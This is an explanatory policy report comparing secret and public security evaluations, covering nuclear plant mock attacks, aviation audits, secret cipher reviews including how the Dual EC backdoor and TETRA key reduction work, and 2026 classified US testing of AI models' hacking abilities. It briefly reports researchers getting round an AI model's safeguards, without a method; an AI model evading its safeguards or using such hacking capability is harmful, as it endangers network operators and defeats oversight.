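The NRC ran 33 exercises at 18 sites in 2025 and rated 30 effective, one marginal and two ineffective. In a marginal exercise, the attackers reach some equipment before the guards stop them, but the guards save enough of it to prevent a disaster. Federal law requires the NRC to send Congress a classified and an unclassified report on the results each year. The public version doesn't name plants or describe the deficiencies inspectors found, as Power Magazine noted of an earlier edition. The detailed inspection procedure isn't public either.

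Outsiders can use the totals to follow performance over time and check critics' claims. Lyman estimates that about 5–10% of plants still fail each year, but the NRC counted no ineffective exercises in 2020 or 2024, and no more than two in any year from 2018 to 2025.

Other public information is harder to interpret. Eight exercises in those eight years were ineffective, and each time the NRC classed the resulting finding as Green, its lowest grade, for "very low" significance. The NRC could have good reasons for grading a failed defence of a nuclear plant so low. For example, an unrealistic feature of the exercise might have helped the attackers, or the plant might have fixed the problem that afternoon. The details that would explain the grade are in an enclosure that the public can't see.

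The NRC publishes its definition of "effective", which requires guards to carry out their strategy in line with plans that the NRC has approved. Those plans are not public, so here too outsiders know the wording of the threshold but not exactly what it requires.

### What happened when many plants failed

The results used to be much worse. By 1998, the NRC had tested 57 of the 68 plants then operating. The mock attackers achieved their goal at 27 of the 57 (47%), even though the owners had strengthened security before the tests. By Lyman's account, the embarrassed industry pressed the NRC to end the programme, and the NRC did so in the summer of 1998. David Orrik, the former Navy SEAL who led the tests, filed a formal dissent, which senior managers rejected. The dissenters then went to the press, and the NRC reinstated the tests.

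The people responsible for nuclear security knew about the failures from the start. They first responded by ending the measurements, and reversed that decision only after the public found out. Lyman's organisation was a party to the later disputes, so the account is not neutral, but the reversal is hard to explain without the publicity.

In 2005 Congress required the NRC to hold mock attacks at least every three years and to "mitigate any potential conflict of interest" that could affect the results. That law is still in force, but the programme is changing again. In February 2026 the agency's staff proposed to stop calling exercises "effective" or "ineffective" and to stop treating a failed exercise as a finding in itself. The staff argued in NRC's *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) that time-outs and simulated weapons can distort the outcome,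 and that the labels had encouraged a "win or lose" attitude and arguments over scenarios. Plants would still have to correct the weaknesses they found. The staff acknowledged that people might think the plants had become less accountable.

The staff also planned to evaluate an industry-developed scoring system that would limit how many features of the design basis threat a single scenario could combine. They considered this fairer to a private guard force, but admitted that the exercises could appear to no longer test the full threat. The public cannot check whether they do, because the threat is secret.

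The commissioners approved the new approach to outcomes in April and went further than the staff had proposed. Under NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), the agency will finish its current three-year cycle and then switch to observing a single exercise that each plant runs itself. Lyman calls this legally dubious and compares it to an industry proposal from before September 2001, which Orrik had called a rubber stamp. The NRC defends the revisions as a better use of plants' resources and says it keeps the authority to review and approve the scenarios that plants help to write.

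The staff pointed out that, without formal outcomes, the NRC would have to change the format of its annual report to Congress. The public could therefore lose the yearly count of failures because the NRC would no longer produce it, even though nobody has classified it.

### Airports and the restricted manual

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for civil aviation, sets security standards in Annex 17 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, which anyone can obtain. For example, the annex requires states to have passengers and their cabin baggage screened before boarding. ICAO restricts access to its *Aviation Security Manual*, which advises states on how to meet the standards, including how to find weapons.

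Annex 17 leaves room for interpretation, so two countries can comply with the same standard and run quite different checkpoints. ICAO's *Auditing Annex 17 Standards* (2026), from a seminar in Nairobi, was meant to show participants how auditors interpret certain standards and the different ways a state could meet them.

ICAO audits its member states through the Universal Security Audit Programme. It publishes the questions its auditors use (ICAO, 2025), so governments can prepare and anyone can see what the auditors look for. It shares its findings on each country with a smaller audience and does not publish them in full. According to ICAO's *Limited Transparency*, its Assembly asked for a compromise between warning other states about unresolved problems and keeping sensitive details out of public view. ICAO now gives its members an indication of how well the audited state oversees aviation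 security and how far it complies with Annex 17.

This is useful to a government whose airlines fly to the audited country. It can learn that the country's oversight is weak and order extra checks on arriving flights, without knowing which door at which airport has a broken lock. ICAO also offers guidance on "one-stop security", in which one country accepts another's measures as equivalent to its own, so transfer passengers can avoid a second screening. As with Common Criteria, each country skips a repeat check because it has some evidence about the first one.

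An audit mainly examines a state's oversight and compliance, so it can't show whether a particular screener will notice a gun at a busy checkpoint. Some governments send undercover testers to check this and normally keep the results secret.

In 2015, American news media obtained the results of covert tests by the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security. Testers had carried fake explosives and weapons through airport checkpoints in the great majority of attempts. The department reassigned the acting head of the Transportation Security Administration, which runs the checkpoints, and ordered retraining for screeners and new tests of the equipment. It said it had begun making changes when it first learned of the findings, before the leak.

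If that is right, the secret results did lead to action, and the leak's main effect was that an official lost their job. The case is weaker evidence against secret testing than the nuclear one, where the agency had cancelled the tests. In both cases, though, the public learned how bad the results were only through a leak.

### The two systems part by part

Nuclear and aviation security draw the line between public and secret in different places:

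| Part | US nuclear plants | Aviation |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Public guide to describing an attacker; the real description is secret | General aims in Annex 17; detailed national assessments are normally secret |
| Method | Public outline of mock attacks; detailed procedure is restricted | Public audit questions; restricted security manual; secret methods for covert tests |
| Test items | Secret attack scenarios | Secret details of what undercover testers carry and how they hide it |
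| Threshold | Public definitions that depend on secret plans | Public standards for audits; no public pass mark for covert tests |
| Result | National totals are public; details of each plant's weaknesses are secret | Member states see indicators for each country; covert test results are normally secret |
| Decision | Plants correct weaknesses, mostly out of public view | States repair their systems; other states can add checks |

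The American public learns more about mock attacks on nuclear plants than about covert tests at airports. Foreign governments learn more about aviation security, because ICAO gives every member some information about every audited state, whereas an IPPAS report goes only to the country that asked for it. Both systems keep the test items secret, and other countries can use the common rules without seeing them.

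### A known attacker and an unknown model

Before a mock attack on a nuclear plant, the regulator has already decided how many attackers there may be and what weapons they may have. The exercise tests whether the plant's guards can stop them. AI evaluators are usually testing the attacker instead. They can build a company network and know exactly how it works, but they don't know what a new model can do to it. When GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's simulated network, the result mainly showed what attackers could do. A nuclear regulator would put that information in the threat assessment, not in a single plant's inspection file.

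The two kinds of result also matter to different people. A plant's operator can repair a weak fence, and hardly anyone else needs to know about it. But if a widely available model can break into well-defended networks, thousands of organisations may need to change their defences, and most of them employ nobody with a security clearance.

Nuclear security has to account for some unknown capabilities. The IAEA warns that defences designed only for known threats might fail against future ones, and advises states to consider credible capabilities that no adversary has yet demonstrated. Nuclear analysts have to estimate those capabilities from intelligence and experience. AI evaluators can test a model directly, but they may not know beforehand which findings will be dangerous to publish.

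## What happened when encryption standards were evaluated in secret?

Outsiders can sometimes find out whether a secret evaluation of a cipher reached the right answer, which they rarely can for a secret test of a nuclear plant or an airport. A cipher is a fixed set of instructions for scrambling a message with a secret key. Once someone publishes or leaks the instructions, outside mathematicians can check the secret reviewers' conclusions, even decades later.

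### The tables and the short key

Until the 1970s, NSA largely controlled what Americans knew about encryption, and the most advanced techniques were classified, according to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). The National Bureau of Standards (now NIST) wanted a single published cipher to protect the government's unclassified data. It asked NSA to help evaluate the candidates and chose an IBM design, which became the Data Encryption Standard (DES).

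The DES algorithm was public, but IBM wouldn't explain all of its design. Critics worried about its key and its S-boxes, the tables that swap small groups of bits for others at each step. IBM said that NSA had learned something sensitive while testing the design and had asked the company not to discuss it. Some outsiders suspected that NSA had built a trapdoor into the cipher and pushed for a short key. A DES key has 56 bits, which allows about 72 quadrillion possibilities, and a large enough machine could try them all.

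A Senate committee looked into these suspicions in late 1977. Its staff interviewed people at NSA, IBM and elsewhere, and wrote a classified study. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's four-page *Unclassified Summary* (1978) concluded that NSA had convinced IBM that a shorter key was sufficient and had "indirectly assisted" with the tables, but had not tampered with the design. The committee admitted that it couldn't settle the scientific arguments about the key, but reported that most of the scientists it consulted thought DES would be adequate for at least five to ten years.

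Readers of the summary could not check its claims about the tables, but later evidence supported them. Around 1990 the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a method called differential cryptanalysis. An attacker encrypts pairs of slightly different messages and uses the differences between the results to work out the key. DES resisted this far better than similar ciphers did. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, who had worked on DES at IBM, disclosed that the designers had known about the attack 20 years earlier and had chosen the tables to withstand it. After talks with NSA, they had kept this secret because explaining the tables would have revealed an attack that worked on many other ciphers. It is still unclear how much of the strengthening was NSA's work, since Coppersmith credited IBM.

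The critics had a better case on the key's length. At a workshop in 1976, most participants thought that a machine to search every key would cost $10 million to $12 million and take between six months and ten years. One scientist predicted that by 1990 a $72 million machine could do it in a day. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a key in under three days. Richard George, who helped evaluate DES for NSA, told an audience in 2011 that the agency had not put in a backdoor. According to Route Fifty's *NSA reveals its secret* (2011), the evaluators hadn't expected DES to last so long, so they didn't provide a way to lengthen the key.

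Still, the key length was public, so critics could argue about it in 1976, and users who wanted more protection could later switch to Triple DES, which applies the cipher three times.

### Five reviewers and a secret cipher

In April 1993 the US government proposed a chip called Clipper, which would encrypt phone calls but let police with legal authority listen to them. Two agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, an arrangement known as key escrow. Clipper used Skipjack, a cipher that the NSA had designed and classified as Secret. To reassure the public, the president promised to let respected outside experts examine Skipjack and report what they found.

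NIST invited 11 experts to evaluate Skipjack, a cipher designed by the NSA, on condition that they obtained a security clearance and spoke publicly about their findings without revealing how the cipher worked. Six declined, according to a news report archived on SecLists. The other five first met the NSA's designers on 21 June 1993 and issued their report on 28 July. *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report* (Brickell, Denning and colleagues, 1993) found no significant risk that anyone would discover a shortcut for breaking the cipher. The reviewers also estimated that, if the price of computing power halved every 18 months, trying every Skipjack key would become as cheap after 36 years as trying every DES key was in 1993. Skipjack's key had 80 bits, 24 more than DES's, and each extra bit doubles the work, so the price would have to halve 24 times.

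The reviewers acknowledged that five weeks was too short for a full evaluation. Dozens of NSA staff had tried to break Skipjack, many of them for at least a year. The five outsiders mostly studied NSA's account of that work. They also added their own tests, which Dorothy Denning ran at NSA with help from its programmers. One reviewer, David Maher of AT&T, was then working on an AT&T telephone device that would contain the chip.

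Their verdict on the cipher has nevertheless held up. NSA declassified Skipjack in 1998, after the government had abandoned Clipper. Biham, Shamir and Alex Biryukov soon found an attack faster than trying every key on a version with 31 of the cipher's 32 rounds. That is a thin margin, but nobody has published a practical attack on the full version.

The flaw was in Clipper's key-escrow system. The reviewers had meant to examine all of Clipper, but they left this part for a later report because its designers hadn't finished it. During each call, a Clipper chip sent a block of data from which the police could recover the key. The chip at the other end was supposed to reject any call without a valid block. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, tested this on an NSA-supplied encryption card from the same family.

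Blaze (2011) recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that the receiving chip relied on a 16-bit checksum. Such a checksum has only 65,536 possible values, so a user could find, by trial and error, a fake block that the receiving chip would accept but that was useless to the police.

Brickell and colleagues had argued that publishing Skipjack would let people build devices with strong encryption and no police access. Blaze got the same result without knowing how the cipher worked, which undermined one of the main reasons for classifying it. NIST (1994) replied that key escrow had met its "basic design objective" of giving users secure communications while preserving lawful wiretaps.

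Blaze thinks Clipper would have failed anyway. A database of everyone's keys would have been an attractive target for spies, and few customers wanted to buy a special chip when ordinary software could encrypt for almost nothing. Only AT&T ever made a full product with the chip. The review had answered whether Skipjack was strong, but most of the public objections were about other things. People who propose cleared reviewers for AI tests also have to decide what those reviewers can examine.

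### A public standard with two unexplained numbers

NIST published its next controversial algorithm, Dual_EC_DRBG (Dual EC), in full. Dual EC generates the random-looking numbers that encryption software needs for its keys. NSA provided the algorithm, as NIST's John Kelsey confirmed publicly after the scandal described below. NIST issued the standard in June 2006. It included two fixed points on a mathematical curve, P and Q, but did not fully explain where they came from.

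The origin of the points matters because of the way the generator works. It is easy to multiply a point on the curve by a number, but practically impossible to recover the number from the result. At each step the generator has a secret number s. It computes s × Q and releases most of that point's first coordinate as output. It also computes s × P, which determines the next secret number. Now suppose that whoever chose the points picked a number d, made sure that P = d × Q, and kept d. From the output, that person can reconstruct s × Q and multiply it by d:

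d × (s × Q) = s × (d × Q) = s × P

The result reveals the generator's next secret number, from which the attacker can compute every later output. The generator drops 16 bits from each output, so the attacker has to try 65,536 possibilities, which takes a computer very little time. According to Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG*, the attack needs 32 bytes of output. Software often sends that much random data unencrypted when it opens a secure connection.

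NIST had several chances to stop this, which *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) reconstructs from emails and drafts that journalists and campaigners obtained. In October 2004, Kelsey asked a colleague on the standards committee where Q came from. The colleague answered that Q was in essence the public key for "some random private key". There was a safer way to generate Q, but NSA had vetoed it and told the colleague not to discuss it publicly. The private key mentioned in the email would have been enough to unlock the backdoor. Kelsey later wrote that he hadn't grasped the significance of the answer at the time. In a draft of the standard, he had noted the limits of his own expertise and asked for help from someone who knew the mathematics, such as "one of the NSA guys".

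According to Kelsey, Niels Ferguson of Microsoft reported the possible attack to the committee in 2005. NSA responded that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way". It also wanted the government's product tests to pass existing devices that used its points. Those tests check that a product follows the standard, so they couldn't catch a weakness in the standard itself.

Ferguson and Dan Shumow, also of Microsoft, described the problem publicly in August 2007. NIST kept the algorithm, saying it had no evidence that anyone had the secret number. It changed its mind only after newspapers reported in September 2013 on classified memos leaked by former NSA contractor Edward Snowden. The New York Times wrote that the memos appeared to confirm that NSA had engineered the weakness. NIST told people to stop using Dual EC and withdrew its support in April 2014, according to FCW's *Panel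 recommends NIST declare independence from NSA* (2014). Nobody has published the secret number, so the evidence for a backdoor is strong but circumstantial.

Bernstein and colleagues point out that dozens of commercial software libraries offered Dual EC, and that one from the company RSA Security used it by default. Reuters reported that NSA had paid RSA $10 million under a deal that included this default. FCW was therefore too reassuring when it reported that Dual EC was not in wide use because experts had long distrusted it. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) had also adopted the algorithm in 2005, after the United States objected to an entire ISO draft and supplied a 153-page replacement.

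NIST asked for an outside review, and the experts blamed a weak encryption standard on a lack of expertise inside NIST and too much trust in NSA, according to Computerworld's *Overreliance on the NSA led to weak crypto standard, NIST advisers find*. NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology's *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014) recommended that NIST hire more specialists and hold open competitions where appropriate. It said NIST could still ask for NSA's advice, but had to be able to "assess it and reject it when warranted".

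NSA helped shape both DES and Dual EC, and nobody would fully explain some of the values in either published algorithm. Those values made DES stronger but apparently made Dual EC breakable. The public evidence was very similar in both cases, yet a critic who suspected a weakness would have been wrong about the tables in DES in 1977 and right about the points in Dual EC in 2006.

### A radio cipher with 48 missing bits

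TETRA is a radio system that police forces, armies, railways and power companies use in more than 100 countries. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) standardised it in 1995. Most of the standard was public, but ETSI kept the ciphers secret and showed them only to manufacturers and others who signed strict confidentiality agreements. A Dutch security firm, Midnight Blue, extracted three of them from a Motorola radio. *All cops are broadcasting* (Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels, 2023) presents the result.

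The cipher for general commercial use, TEA1, officially had an 80-bit key. Before using the key, however, TEA1 feeds its ten bytes one at a time into a register that holds only four. The encryption then depends on 32 bits. The number of keys an attacker has to try falls by a factor of

2⁸⁰ ÷ 2³² = 2⁴⁸, or about 281 trillion.

Meijer and colleagues searched all the remaining possibilities in 52 seconds on an ordinary graphics card. At the same speed, searching every 80-bit key would take about 460 million years.

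The public did not learn of the weakness for about 28 years, though some people knew much earlier. ETSI said that the radio manufacturers knew. Hackaday's *Did TETRA Have a Backdoor Hidden in Encrypted Police and Military Radios* (2023) reports that a leaked American diplomatic cable from 2006, about Italian radios for Iran, described the encryption as "less than 40-bits". Customers were the least likely to know. A pipeline operator that bought a radio with an 80-bit key had no way to learn that most of the key added no security.

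Brian Murgatroyd, who chaired ETSI's TETRA committee, told Zero Day in *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"* that export rules in the early 1990s would not have allowed a cipher with a full-strength 80-bit key to leave Europe. He said a separate group of cryptographers, some of whom worked for governments, designed TEA1 to comply, and that his predecessors did not learn the key had been reduced until they received the finished software. He rejected the word "backdoor". But the export rules don't explain why the key was made to look stronger than it was. Alich, Askeland and colleagues point out in *Cryptanalysis of TETRA Encryption Algorithms Episode 1* that ETSI could have met the same rules with an openly 32-bit key.

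Secrecy seems to have discouraged research on the public part of the standard as well. Meijer and colleagues found another serious flaw in how radios keep time, which could let an attacker decrypt messages whichever cipher the radios used. Anyone could have found this flaw from the published documents, and the researchers suspect that nobody did because the ciphers were secret.

Later public research has largely supported another secret evaluation. A different TETRA cipher, TEA3, contains a table with a repeated entry, which good ciphers normally avoid. Murgatroyd asked British government cryptographers about it, and they said it did not weaken the cipher. The interviewer was sceptical, since a government might want to keep such a weakness for itself. After ETSI released the ciphers in 2024, Alich and colleagues studied TEA3 in detail and found several odd and needlessly weak design choices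 but no practical attack. The British answer was probably honest, but it couldn't reassure anyone until outsiders could check it.

ETSI had planned to keep its newest ciphers secret too. Murgatroyd said this was on the strong recommendation of governments. ETSI reversed the decision in October 2023. It said that public scrutiny allows people to find and fix flaws before a cipher is in widespread use, and gave the Advanced Encryption Standard as its example (ETSI, 2023).

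### AES, Simon and Speck

The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) replaced DES. In 1997 NIST invited cryptographers worldwide to propose designs. It published the 15 that qualified, and the competitors spent the next few years trying to break one another's designs. In 2000 NIST chose Rijndael, designed by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen. NSA also analysed the finalists, but NIST didn't have to depend on NSA's opinion.

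In 2003 the US government approved AES for classified information, with a longer key for Top Secret material, in products that NSA had reviewed. This approval is better evidence of NSA's opinion of AES than a public statement would be, because if NSA knew of a practical way to break AES, it would be risking that another intelligence service would find it too.

The competition followed a principle that cryptographers had long accepted. The Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote in the nineteenth century that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Publishing a good cipher therefore does its users little harm, whereas publishing the questions in an AI test can make them useless for testing.

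A secret system built on an open cipher can be weaker than the cipher itself. ETSI built its newest TETRA ciphers around Rijndael, but Alich and colleagues report that one of them, TEA7, reduces the key to an effective 56 bits before Rijndael uses it. In 2025 Midnight Blue found the same weakness in an extra layer of encryption that some TETRA customers buy for sensitive calls. According to The Stack, one version used AES with a 128-bit key but cut its effective strength to 56 bits. ETSI responded that suppliers and customers choose the algorithm and key between themselves, heise online's *Digital public authority radio* reports.

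NSA's reputation after Dual EC affected the reception of two ciphers that may have been sound. In 2013 it published Simon and Speck, which were designed for small, cheap devices, and the United States later proposed them to ISO. Delegates from several countries, including Germany, Japan and Israel, objected. They had the specifications of both ciphers but wanted a fuller account of how NSA had designed them, and some worried that it knew of an attack they didn't. NSA dropped the weaker versions, but the ISO subcommittee that had once accepted Dual EC stopped work on both ciphers in 2018. Another ISO group adopted them for radio tags. Nobody has published a practical attack on either full cipher.

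### Which secret reviews become public

These cases don't show how often secret evaluation works. Skipjack was closely related to the ciphers in NSA's Type 1 equipment, whose record remains secret. Blaze believed in 2011 that Skipjack was the only NSA-designed secret-key cipher the agency had ever released.

Outsiders mostly learn about secret ciphers when somebody leaks documents or takes a radio apart, which people are more likely to do if they suspect a problem. Suppose an agency evaluated 100 ciphers and got 90 right. If half of the ten failures became public but only one in 30 of the successes did, outsiders would know of five failures and three successes. They would estimate a failure rate of about 63%, when the true rate was 10%.

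A flaw can also stay hidden after researchers find it. Meijer and colleagues learned that researchers at Ruhr University Bochum had received TEA1 from an anonymous source and found the same weakness, but didn't intend to publish it. If Midnight Blue had chosen a different project, TEA1 might still be considered an 80-bit cipher.

In these cases, government cryptographers gave reliable answers when their government wanted strong encryption, as with the tables in DES, a cipher NSA expected American banks to rely on. The results were worse when the government also wanted to read other people's messages or limit what foreigners could buy. A government that tests an AI model's hacking skills in secret may have similarly mixed motives, because its intelligence agencies may want to use those skills.

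## How did the United States come to test AI models in secret?

The NSA helped evaluate DES and designed Skipjack, and in June 2026 the president gave it a similar job for AI. Its director decides which models are so good at hacking that the government should see them early. Officials had planned since 2024 to run some AI tests in secret, but only to supplement unclassified tests led by a civilian agency. By autumn 2026, that agency had almost stopped publishing results, and the government was also withholding the rules for its reviews of new models.

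### A civilian lead and classified specialists

In October 2024 President Joe Biden issued a national security memorandum on AI. It put the US AI Safety Institute, a new unit of NIST, in charge of most unclassified testing. Developers could volunteer a model for testing before release. The institute would check whether the model could help with cyberattacks or biological or chemical weapons, and what harm it might do when acting on its own. The institute had 180 days to start testing at least two frontier models.

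Agencies with special expertise would add classified tests. The NSA had 120 days to build the capacity to measure, quickly and systematically, how much a model could speed up hacking. The Energy Department, which looks after the country's nuclear warheads, would lead all tests for nuclear and radiological risks, classified or not. It needed facilities that could handle restricted data, the legal category for secret information about nuclear weapons, and had to finish its first evaluation within 30 days of receiving a model. Where appropriate, it would give the model extra training first, because tests of the ordinary version might miss abilities that a determined user could draw out.

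Classified chemical and biological tests were to come later. Officials had 210 days to write a plan for them, and the Energy Department had 270 days to set up a pilot project. The plan had to include safeguards against anyone mistaking the tests for weapons development. If a government asks a model how to make a nerve agent, a foreign intelligence service that hears about it can't easily tell whether the purpose is defensive.

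The 2026 order changed only the arrangements for cyber risks:

| Risk | Unclassified tests (2024 memorandum) | Classified tests (2024 memorandum) | Added by the June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | US AI Safety Institute | NSA | Classified benchmark, with the decision left to NSA's director |
| Chemical and biological weapons | US AI Safety Institute | A plan by several agencies and an Energy Department pilot | Nothing |
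| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Energy Department | Energy Department | Nothing |
| Models acting on their own | US AI Safety Institute | No agency named | Nothing |

The civilian institute was supposed to connect the two kinds of testing. Other agencies had to send it their results within 30 days, as far as the rules on classified information allowed. The institute would pass warnings on to developers and report to the president at least once a year.

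In November 2024 the institute also became chair of the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members, including the NSA, ten of the Energy Department's laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. They planned to write new tests and assess risks together. By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part.

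### More than 40 evaluations

President Donald Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, re-established the institute in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI continued to test models and published some of the results. It released a report on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025 and another on DeepSeek's V4 Pro on 1 May 2026. According to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*, CAISI concluded that DeepSeek had underperformed in areas including accuracy, security and cost efficiency.

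On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. CAISI had not published all of these evaluations. Developers often gave it versions with weakened or missing safeguards, so that evaluators could see what a model could do when it didn't refuse. Much of this work was probably confidential for commercial reasons, not classified.

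The agreements also "support testing in classified environments". That wording allows for classified tests but doesn't guarantee them, although Nextgov/FCW wrote that the models would be tested in such environments.

The announcement soon disappeared from the government's website. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* reported that by the following Monday the link led to an error message and later to CAISI's general site. The Commerce Department and the White House did not immediately explain the removal.

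### From Mythos to an executive order

Until then, the administration had mostly opposed new controls on AI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the May agreements a sharp change. A legal analysis on Mondaq attributes the change to models that could find and exploit serious software flaws without human help, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. Anthropic had initially given Mythos only to selected organisations, which used it to look for vulnerabilities.

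In late April the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, held two meetings with companies and trade groups about the risks of advanced AI models. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported that the office was also discussing a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety tests of AI used by federal, state and local governments.

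A draft executive order would have given NSA, the Treasury and other agencies 90 days to test new models, according to CyberScoop. Trump postponed the order hours before the planned announcement. On 2 June, he signed a version with a 30-day limit, without a ceremony. PBS quoted a White House statement that the government was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models" because doing so would harm free speech and innovation.

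### The order clause by clause

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register published on 5 June, covers testing. It begins by giving the Treasury, the NSA and the Department of Homeland Security's cyber-defence agency 60 days to set up the new system. The cyber-defence agency was in poor shape for a new task because the administration had cut its staff by a third, according to the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute.

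The three had to consult several officials, including the commerce secretary, through the director of NIST. The order didn't mention CAISI, so it didn't abolish the centre or forbid it to test models. But NIST had only an advisory role in the new process, although the 2024 memorandum had put a NIST unit in charge of unclassified cyber tests.

Clause (a) requires the agencies to "develop and maintain a classified benchmarking process" for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. The process must also set the threshold at which a model becomes a *covered frontier model*. Agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", which lets them decide how much to share.

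The clause then gives "such a determination" to NSA's director, who must consult other officials. It is not entirely clear whether the director sets the general threshold, decides whether a particular model has reached it, or does both. In a letter about the order, Senator Ted Budd took the clause to mean that the director also decides when to share assessments.

Clause (b) concerns a voluntary framework that lets developers ask the government whether a model in development is likely to be covered. They can give the government access to a covered model, with protections for confidential information and intellectual property. They can also work with the government to choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can improve their defences before attackers have the same tool.

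Under the order, the government has access to a model for up to 30 days before the date when the developer plans to give it to "other trusted partners". News reports often describe this period as the 30 days before the model's release, but the public may have to wait longer.

Suppose a company wants to give its new model to selected banks and power companies on 1 October, and asks whether the model is covered. The agencies run their secret benchmark, and NSA's director decides that the model is covered. The company may never learn what score would have kept it below the threshold. The company can then let the government use the model from 1 September while the two sides agree on a list of partners. The banks and power companies get the model on 1 October and spend, say, three weeks repairing flaws it finds in their systems. The company might then release the model to everyone on 22 October,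 51 days after the government first had access.

Clause (c) rules out reading the section as authority for a mandatory licence or permit to develop or release a model.

The order classifies mainly the method and the test items, two of the six parts of an evaluation. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the threshold is classified too. The general threat, AI-assisted hacking, is public. The order does not specify who may see the results, and it does not classify the framework for access and trusted partners.

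### Voluntary review and a forced shutdown

Clause (c) limits only what officials can do under section 3, and the government had other powers. On Friday 12 June, ten days after the president signed the order, the Commerce Department's export-control office gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with a directive on two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Protect Democracy, a campaign group, later sued over the framework. Its court filing *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) says the office had never before used the authority behind the directive to control access to a model.

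Sy and Hudgins reported for PBS that the head of Amazon had told the White House that researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The government restricted foreign access to the model, and Anthropic said it could comply only by cutting off every user. The company argued that other models, including some that anyone could download, could do the same things. Officials released few details of the researchers' findings, so most outsiders couldn't judge who was right. A Wall Street Journal reporter told PBS that some cybersecurity experts who had seen the findings thought the government had overreacted.

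Before lifting the restrictions on 30 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of trusted partners whose names it didn't disclose. OpenAI also agreed that month, without any public order, to limit new models to partners approved by the government.

Companies deciding in July whether to join the voluntary system therefore knew that the government could stop a competitor's product within hours. This gave them a strong reason to cooperate, although it didn't make the framework compulsory.

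### CAISI's reports stop, mostly

On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the new order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story, which relied on unnamed sources. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was one of the officials who gave the instruction. The administration was reportedly worried that advanced models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI was expected to continue its internal tests and its work with other agencies.

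The executive order contains no such ban. The instruction also covered much more than the classified benchmark, including CAISI's public reports, which had been unclassified from the start.

In a letter of 26 June, Budd asked Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to let CAISI publish again "to the extent possible". He supported NSA's part in the new system, but argued that open results help other researchers and that the DeepSeek reports had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). By August, other members of Congress were asking about the missing reports.

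Despite the pause, CAISI and AISI published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July. Nobody in the government has publicly explained the exception. Officials may have been willing to publish the weaknesses and abilities of a Chinese model but not those of American ones, or the British partner may have made a difference.

NIST also continued work that had little to do with weapons. In late July it launched the AI Technology Evaluation, a programme that tests models on hidden datasets and publishes their scores. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes it as a way to grade performance in selected areas. But a model's score for sorting genetic variants doesn't measure how well it could break into a hospital's network.

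### Rules that only some companies have read

The order's 60-day period ended on 1 August. Two days later, the White House said the voluntary framework was complete but wouldn't reveal its contents. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. An official told Axios that the materials were unclassified, but that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

On 4 August, White House staff went through the framework with a larger group of companies. Fortune (2026) reported that those present agreed to the framework. Most of what the public knows about its text comes from people briefed on these meetings who spoke to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

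By their account, the framework covers only closed models, which companies run on their own computers and don't let users download. A covered model must also have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a risk to national security, but the framework defines neither condition clearly. It explicitly places no restrictions on open models after their release. The order itself doesn't distinguish between open and closed models.

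During the 30-day government review, the developer would store the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access, and keep detailed logs of who used it. Several government offices would take part. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. Testing a model at that stage makes sense because an earlier version may behave differently from the product, but it leaves the company less time to fix any problems the reviewers find.

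Companies outside the meetings, many of which have less advanced models, did not know what the framework required. It was also unclear whether foreign governments could become trusted partners. In September, more than two dozen organisations from the political left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, Semafor reported.

If the sources described the framework accurately, publishing it would not have revealed the classified threshold, because the text doesn't give a precise threshold. Other developers would have learned what to expect, and the public would have learned which agencies review a model. The administration could still have had reason to withhold particular passages, such as any on where companies store unreleased models.

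### Thirty records and no pages

Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August. It also asked for the names of participating companies and the legal basis for the system, but not for the secret benchmark. It argued that the order classifies only the benchmarking, so the rest should be available. On 1 September it sued the National Cyber Director's office, the White House science office, the Commerce Department and the Treasury, as Allen (2026) announced on the group's behalf in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*.

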